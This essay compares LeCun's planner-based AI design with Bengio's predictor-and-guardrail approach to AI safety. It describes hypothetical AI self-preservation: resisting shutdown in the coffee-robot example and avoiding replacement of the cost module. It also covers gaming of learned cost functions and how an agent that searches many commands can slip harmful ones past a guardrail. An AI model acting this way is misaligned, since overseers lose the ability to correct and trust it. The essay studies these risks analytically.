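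Progress in 2026 was fast. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, reports 86% success on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35% for Meta's V-JEPA 2.1. Slot-JEPA succeeded at placing an object 77% of the time, while V-JEPA 2.1 never did. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports 82% to 100% on four benchmark tasks. But these models aren't reliable yet. Tech Times reported in late May on preprints from LeCun's circle that showed current models to be brittle.

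All of this is evidence about the world model and the planner. Almost none of it bears on the intrinsic cost, on which the safety of LeCun's design depends, because these planners mostly measure how far they are from a goal. If the goal is a photograph of a clean table, a plan that sweeps the dishes onto the floor, out of the camera's view, could score as well as one that carries them to the sink.

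RoboJEPA also predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent a 10% chance of breaking a vase. And a robot planning a few seconds of arm movement has nothing to gain by staying switched on or acquiring resources. The good behaviour of these robots is therefore weak evidence about how a planner that looks months ahead would behave.

### The cost module

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that LeCun's design would probably produce the goals Bengio fears. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he starts with the costs LeCun suggests, which include hunger, pain and a lack of novelty. If "hunger" means a low battery, a planner that predicts its owners might not recharge it can lower its expected cost by persuading them to, or lower it further by securing a charger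 they don't control. Pain and curiosity lead to similar plans, because people can hurt a machine or leave it with nothing interesting to do.

Some of the self-interest is deliberate. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes damage to the agent among the intrinsic costs, along with breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour. An engineer has good reason to add a cost for damage, so that a robot doesn't walk off ledges, but the same cost also gives a planner with enough foresight a reason to avoid being dismantled.

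Byrnes argues that removing these costs wouldn't be enough. A system may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it a reason to gain resources and stay in operation. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either. People who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can be good colleagues, but they also have other motives, such as friendship and a sense of fairness. Someone without those motives might cooperate only as long as it benefited them.

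LeCun does want to include such motives. He suggests, in only a few phrases, that the machine could find praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether one is praising the robot, and whether one is in pain. A network would learn to predict the scores, and engineers would then freeze it and put it in the cost module.

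A planner could get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would be in company, free of pain and grateful. Byrnes doesn't claim that the machine would do exactly this. He argues that the frozen network learned from ordinary scenes, while a capable planner can bring about scenes unlike any the network was trained on. The planner will look for whatever the network scores highest, including things it scores highly by mistake. For example, it might find that a video of happy people with a certain odd texture scores better than real happy people.

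The critic has the same weakness. It learned to predict costs from past experience but must evaluate plans that nobody has tried. If it wrongly predicts a very low cost for one such plan in a million, a planner that considers millions of plans is likely to find that plan.

A commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract representations, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the first problem less severe. But those representations would be harder for people to label and would keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed.

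LeCun generally answers that people set the objectives. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying of JEPA-based systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". If he is right, the planner can't develop a separate goal unnoticed, which removes one danger. But this doesn't help with Byrnes's examples, where the machine does exactly what its cost function specifies, and it makes a mistake in the goals more serious because the planner can only pursue those goals.

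An advantage of the design over a language model is that an engineer knows which part holds the goals and which part holds the predictions. Byrnes himself says this allows interventions that wouldn't otherwise be possible. He also thinks the problem can probably be solved, because human brains have something like a cost module and people are often kind. He shows that nobody has yet written down a cost function that would make a powerful planner safe, but he doesn't show that it's impossible.

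### Fetching the coffee

LeCun had already argued about this in public in 2019, three years before he published the design and before most people had heard of language models. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article arguing that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the long Facebook argument that followed.

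Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off first, with probability $p$, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing it raises the robot's chance of success from $1-p$ to 1. The best policy is therefore to press the button, however small $p$ is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

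Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they or their machines may retaliate. If pressing the button brings a probability $q$ of failure, the robot should press it only when $p$ is greater than $q$. LeCun answered that designers would add a safeguard to the objective. If the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button carries a penalty of $c$, the robot should press it only when $p$ is greater than $c$, so it should never press when $c$ is above 1. He compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one.

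Both replies are correct, but they change Russell's example, as he pointed out with some irritation. He had shown that a goal can create a reason to resist shutdown. LeCun was arguing that competent engineers would design the machine so that something outweighed that reason. They may not be able to do this for every route the machine might find, and another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many caveats to write them all in. Suppose a robot has 20 ways to prevent a shutdown, such as locking a door or hiding the remote control, and its designers have a 95% chance of thinking of each. If these chances are independent, the designers have a 36% chance of thinking of all 20. A more capable planner finds more ways, and with 100 the chance falls to 0.6%.

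A broader penalty, on anything that makes the machine harder to switch off, could cover many routes at once. The designers would then have to measure reliably how hard the machine is to switch off in situations they hadn't foreseen, which is Byrnes's problem again. Russell proposed instead that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. Bengio said he liked this approach.

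LeCun also said that the robot's interest in staying alive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand but much less true of his 2022 design, in which the agent tries to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run and so has to keep recharging its battery. In 2019 he thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. The 2022 objectives are open-ended, and their main safeguard against selfishness is the few phrases about empathy.

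There is a similar tension over correcting mistakes. LeCun told Russell that objectives must be updatable, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. Three years later he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, even to "external modifications", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. These statements may be compatible, since the critic can still learn, and perhaps he would let engineers install a new cost module while preventing the machine or a stranger from changing it. But a planner scores every future with its current cost module. If it predicts that a replacement would make it act in ways the current module scores badly, avoiding the replacement will have a lower cost.

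LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, citing orangutans, which are intelligent but don't try to dominate one another. That may be true only of animals. The planner in his own design adds up predicted discomfort, so a step that prevents 50 units of it indirectly counts exactly as much as one that does so directly. Orangutans are also solitary and may have little to gain from dominance, in which case the theory of instrumental goals wouldn't predict that they would seek it.

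LeCun's last line of defence was a second machine, built only to stop the first. He expected it to win every time if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He only asserted this, and it is doubtful as a rule about conflict because a defender has to guard every opening, while an attacker often needs only one. When LeCun suggested that AI systems could also set the objectives for other AI systems, Bengio replied that learned critics tend to be biased, and that a network optimised against a fixed critic ends up producing one kind of output over and over. Byrnes's heroin example illustrates the same failure.

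LeCun gave the best real example in the exchange. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, because objectives need correcting when bad effects appear. Russell said this proved his point, since a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable. Both readings fit the facts. Facebook did choose badly, and it could fix the mistake because its ranking software could not predict the change and prevent it. A planner with a good model of its owners would have the means to do so, though whether it also had a motive would depend on its objectives.

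Bengio mostly mediated in the exchange. He thought it unclear whether people could solve the problem for certain, but reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. He was already worried that mistakes in objectives become easier to exploit, and more harmful, as the systems pursuing them grow more powerful. His current argument about instrumental goals is a stronger version of that worry, so it can't have started as a complaint about language models.

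TurnTrout argues in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants all missed the question they should have been debating, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a realistic environment and the objectives people are likely to choose. The criticism is fair, because Russell's example proves only that the probability is above zero, and LeCun's safeguards show only that it is below one. LeCun had an excuse for not going further. He said at the time that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for pursuing an objective in the real world. Agents now invent such strategies, and LeCun has published a design for a machine that would do so by planning.

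### What only human text supplies

One part of Bengio's worry does depend on the training data. A language model can plead for its life or sacrifice itself for others without being rewarded for it or having a plan that requires it, because people have written about such behaviour so often. The agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no way to learn this behaviour.

Diffusion models show that avoiding autoregressive generation doesn't remove these drives learned from people, though avoiding text might. A JEPA trained on internet video would still learn from many people protecting themselves, and a good one would predict that behavior. But LeCun's planner uses such predictions only to work out what will happen next, and it chooses its own actions to minimize a cost function.

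Imitation could return through other parts of the design. LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour, and two of them use human examples: training a policy to copy an expert, and inferring an expert's goals from their behaviour. An objective inferred in the second way could include the expert's wish to stay alive along with the task. One commenter on Byrnes's post proposed training a network on text and video to predict how people would feel, and using its predictions in the cost module, which sets the machine's goals. A predictor trained partly on human text would then help set those goals.

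There would be good reasons to train such a system on human writing as well. Human writing is full of self-interest, but it also contains most of what people have worked out about keeping promises and asking permission, and the stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behaviour by imitation alone. A robot trained only on video and its own movements would have no stories of doomed computers to imitate, but its designers would have to put everything it needed to know about decency into the cost module some other way.

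## How far the two remedies agree

LeCun thinks his proposal and Bengio's are opposites. In February 2026, after Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, LeCun wrote that he disagreed with "the whole premise". The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply. He doesn't think any system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but he thinks this is because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended "the exact opposite", systems that can do nothing except pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails.

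LeCun and Bengio both want a system to predict what an action will do before taking it, and to reject the action if the predicted outcome is bad. Their proposals look much more alike when written as decision rules.

### Two decision rules

LeCun's planner tries out plans in its world model and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Let $\hat s(a)$ be the states that the model predicts for a plan $a$, $T$ the cost of doing the task slowly or badly, and $G_i$ the guardrail costs, each with a weight $\lambda_i$. The planner chooses

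$$a^* = \arg\min_a \Big[\, T(\hat s(a)) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, G_i(\hat s(a)) \Big].$$

A guardrail cost might measure how close a robot's arm comes to a person. If the planner minimises a weighted sum of the task cost $T$ and the guardrail costs, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail. LeCun seemed to rule this out in February, when he wrote that the system "must" abide by its guardrails. On that reading, the planner minimises $T$ alone and considers only plans whose guardrail costs are all zero.

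Bengio's guardrail doesn't choose actions. It checks an action that another system proposes. In the version that Bengio and colleagues define, the designers name a harmful event $H$. The Predictor $Q$ then estimates the probability of $H$ in the current context $c$ twice, once assuming that the system takes the action and once assuming that it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the action if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(a)) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{nothing})) \ge \alpha,$$

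where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds and $\alpha$ is a threshold. The paper applies this rule to the release of an answer, but an agent's command can take the answer's place.

The next step in Bengio's programme is an agent of its own. He told 80,000 Hours that one could ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal $U$ and a safety goal $S$. Taking the action with the highest answer gives a policy:

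$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(U \text{ and } S \mid c, \mathrm{do}(a)).$$

In both designs, the part that makes predictions has no goals of its own. The goals come from LeCun's cost module, or from the questions people ask Bengio's Predictor. LeCun's complaint that a system without an objective is useless is therefore a weak objection to Bengio's agent, which gets its objective from the user. Even the guardrail has a goal, since Bengio described its accept-or-reject decision as an agentic choice made only to avoid dangerous actions.

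### Deleting a backup

Suppose an agent has to upgrade a company's database before midnight, but the disk is too full. It could delete an old backup and start the upgrade immediately, or copy the backup to another machine first. The figures below are invented. The penalty is 1 for each hour of work, 24 for failing to upgrade, and $\lambda$ for permanently losing the company's data.

| Action | Time | Chance of losing data | Expected cost, $\lambda = 100$ | Expected cost, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | Rise in log-odds of loss |
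|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup, then upgrade | 1 hour | 2% | 3.0 | 21 | 3.0 |
| Copy the backup, then upgrade | 3 hours | 0.2% | 3.2 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Don't upgrade | none | 0.1% | 24.1 | 25 | 0 |

LeCun's planner deletes the backup if its designers set $\lambda$ at 100 and copies it if they set $\lambda$ at 1,000. The choice changes at about 111. The world model correctly predicts a 2% risk in both cases, so the choice depends entirely on $\lambda$, the weight the designers give to the data.

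A strict constraint spares the designers from weighing data loss against other goals, but they must still decide how much risk to allow. If they forbid every plan that could lose data, the planner has no permitted option, because the disk might fail even if nobody touches it. If they forbid only plans with more than a 1% chance of loss, the planner copies the backup. LeCun's guardrail is then a threshold on the predicted probability of harm, as Bengio's is.

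With $\alpha = 1$, Bengio's guardrail lets an action multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. So it blocks deleting the backup, which multiplies them by 20, but allows copying it, which only doubles them. The agent that the guardrail monitors has to propose copying, whereas LeCun's planner compares the options itself.

Bengio's own agent would also compare deleting the backup with copying it first. Suppose the upgrade finishes by midnight 99% of the time with deletion and 95% of the time with copying, and the chance of keeping all the data is 98% and 99.8% respectively. If the risks are independent, the probability of finishing on time without losing any data is 97.0% for deleting (0.99 × 0.98) and 94.8% for copying (0.95 × 0.998). Under its rule, the agent would delete the backup, because the rule counts a late upgrade and a permanent loss of data as equally bad. The agent also needs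 the guardrail to mark one of these failures as worse than the other.

### Risk compared with doing nothing

Measuring risk against inaction has the odd effect of allowing riskier actions when inaction is already risky. In the example, the guardrail stops any action that would raise the chance of loss from 0.1% to more than about 0.27%. If the disk were already failing, with a 50% chance of losing the data, the same threshold would allow an action that raised the chance to 72%. Inaction would also be a poor fallback in that case. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but note that an agent would need a separate safe default for situations where it isn't.

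Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten actions in a row each raise the log-odds by 0.9, the guardrail passes all of them, even though together they raise a 0.1% risk to 89%. The researchers suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget for a whole deployment. LeCun's planner already adds up costs over the whole plan, so it would account for the total, provided the harm comes within the period it simulates.

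### Who decides what counts as harm

Under LeCun's proposal, engineers would build the guardrails into the system. In a late 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun proposed hard-coded goals and guardrails that prevent specific actions, The Decoder reported. He compared them to the social inhibitions that evolution gave people.

Bengio wants the designers to describe the harm in ordinary language. He thinks society should set the threshold, and could set it differently for different kinds of harm. He told 80,000 Hours that much work on provably safe AI requires a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and that writing one is essentially impossible where people and society are concerned. He didn't mention LeCun, but the objection applies to any hard-coded guardrail against something as vague as manipulation or loss of dignity, though much less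 to one that keeps a robot's arm away from people.

Ordinary language is vague too, and Bengio relies on the Predictor to treat vagueness as uncertainty. Suppose the rule forbids losing "important data" and the backup contains only old activity logs. If the Predictor gives a 30% probability that "important data" includes these logs, it puts the chance of harm from deleting them at 30% or more, and the guardrail blocks the command. A hard-coded rule that lists only customer records would allow the deletion. But Bengio's guardrail may refuse a lot of harmless work whenever its instructions are unclear.

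Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say their own definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and the Predictor isn't trained to optimise against it. This is a fair defence of the Predictor, but it doesn't extend to the agent, which searches for actions that the Predictor will rate as safe under the designers' wording. If that wording leaves something out, the agent has the same incentive to exploit the gap as LeCun's planner has to exploit one in its cost function.

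### What the predictor learns from

LeCun wants the system to correct its world model whenever a plan turns out differently from the prediction. A robot that drops a wet cup should expect wet cups to slip from then on. Under Bengio's rule of consequence-invariant training, the system would learn this only in a later training run, though engineers could describe the dropped cup in the Predictor's input.

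The two remedies differ less than they seem to. Correcting a world model makes its predictions match what happened and doesn't reward it for causing one outcome over another. Bengio compared the Predictor's use of other agents' records to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. LeCun proposes a similar method. The main difference is that LeCun's planner chooses many of the experiences its model learns from, while Bengio's Predictor trains on a fixed set of records.

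The Predictor comes close to planning when its forecasts can change the future. In Bengio's example, someone asks a widely trusted AI who will win an election, and whichever candidate it names then wins, so either answer would be accurate. The Predictor can forecast what would happen after each announcement, but something has to choose which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. That software chooses between futures according to a stated cost function, as LeCun's planner does. A criterion about harm may not settle which candidate ought to win, in which case the software could decline to answer.

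### Searching for the model's mistakes

Every rule above depends on a learned model, so each shares the weakness of the critic in LeCun's design. Because a strong planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful command in 10,000, at random. An agent that proposes one harmful command a day will get one through about every 27 years. Suppose another agent tests 10,000 different harmful commands on a copy of the guardrail and proposes the one with the lowest risk estimate. It has a 63% chance of getting one through on the first day. The guardrail is equally accurate in both cases, but the second agent searches for commands the guardrail wrongly approves.

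Bengio accepts that no guardrail will be perfect, and he called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless". One of his two replies is that the Predictor should report a confidence interval as well as a probability, so that the guardrail can reject cases where the estimate is unreliable. If the Predictor puts the risk of a command at 0.2% but its interval extends to 15%, the guardrail should block the command. If this catches 99% of the harmful commands that would otherwise get through in the example above, an agent that tests 10,000 commands has only a 1% chance of success, but one that tests a million is back to 63%. Rejecting uncertain cases makes mistakes harder to find, but the interval is itself a learned estimate, and a search will tend to find cases where the Predictor is confident and wrong.

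His other reply is to train the policy and the guardrail together, as a single network that answers two kinds of question. The developers can then keep the policy from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. If the training works as he hopes, this deals with the worry that a policy could learn to beat a separate guardrail. He described the principle to 80,000 Hours but did not give a tested procedure.

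Joint training also has a drawback: if one network mistakes the only backup for a duplicate, it may both propose deleting the backup and approve the deletion. When the interviewer suggested that an independently built monitor would be more likely to notice another model's misbehaviour, Bengio agreed completely. A separate guardrail has that independence, but the agent it watches may have trained against it, a problem that a shared network avoids.

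According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. Those systems will be harder for a guardrail to check because the companies train their agents separately and with reinforcement learning. Bengio says a guardrail isn't the full answer and is partly meant to gain time. He prefers it to existing monitors because small ones are easy to outwit and large ones may be deceptive themselves. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared the large ones to a prison guard who can't be trusted with the keys.

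LeCun didn't discuss errors in the world model in his February post or, according to The Decoder's report, in the debate with Brown. His design comes closest to addressing them through frequent replanning, which helps when a cup slips but comes too late if the first action deletes the only backup. His latent variable $z$ lets the model represent several possible futures, but it doesn't indicate when a situation is unlike any the model was trained on.

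Engineers could add such a warning to LeCun's design. They could train several world models and penalize any plan for which the models' predictions differ. The planner would then avoid unfamiliar plans for much the same reason that Bengio's guardrail rejects uncertain ones, and it would have the same weakness wherever all the models were wrong in the same way.

### What each of them can promise

LeCun often says that his systems would be safe "by construction". A planner with strict constraints does guarantee that the chosen plan violates no guardrail in the world model's prediction. Whether the plan violates one in reality depends on how accurate the prediction is, and he has offered no theorem about that. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a 2025 discussion in which he compared AI safety to aircraft safety, as something to achieve through careful engineering and regulation.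 But engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, and Bengio worries about failures after which people could no longer make corrections.

Bengio's theorem covers only the Predictor behind its guardrail. In the May interview, he said the same kind of mathematics could give an agent the same guarantees, but the July paper doesn't attempt this. Neither man has yet published a proof of safety for the systems that would compete with LeCun's planner.

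Bengio was already planning for agents in April 2025, when he gave a talk describing predictors without goals as building blocks for safe systems, including agentic ones. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had focused his presentations on the version without goals and could have communicated the idea better. LeCun's post in February replied to that simpler version. Both programmes now include agents, and the dispute is now about how to build them. LeCun would build the planner and its guardrails as one system from the start, while Bengio wants an honest predictor first and expects the full agent to take years rather than months. He also expects it to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford.

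### What they say about the danger

The two men have argued about risk more often than about each other's designs. In 2019, Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot, in an exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun argued that it does not. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* reports that LeCun, then at Meta, regarded the risk as essentially a solvable engineering problem.

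LeCun told Brown in 2025 that doomsday scenarios are exaggerated. He argued that AI becomes dangerous only if it is autonomous, and that LLMs can't plan intelligently enough to pose an existential threat. A few months later he said that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, which is consistent with his earlier argument because a system can do a lot of damage without threatening humanity. But his case against an existential threat depends on how well LLM agents plan, and they have improved quickly since.

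Bengio has moved a little towards LeCun's view that the problem is solvable. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported in January that Bengio's new research had shifted his outlook "by a big margin". But Bengio doubts that companies racing one another will stop to adopt a safer method. Asked in the May interview about people who dismiss the risk, he recommended that they read the experiments and the theory before committing to a view. He admitted that he had ignored such arguments for years because he wanted to feel good about his work. He didn't name LeCun, and he agreed with the interviewer that discussing people's motives is no substitute for answering their arguments.

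Both have also come to fear that AI could concentrate power. In 2024, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". Two years later, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship was probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, because he could now see a technical way to prevent loss of control.

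LeCun's and Bengio's remedies for concentrated control of AI conflict directly. LeCun wants many open AI systems, so that a handful of companies can't control what people see and hear. Bengio wants a coalition of governments to share control of the most powerful systems. In his 2025 talk, he acknowledged that open models spread power and help safety research, but warned that anyone with a copy can delete the safety code or train the safe behaviour away. That warning also applies to LeCun's planner, because keeping the guardrails in a separate cost module would make them easier for anyone to remove from an open system.
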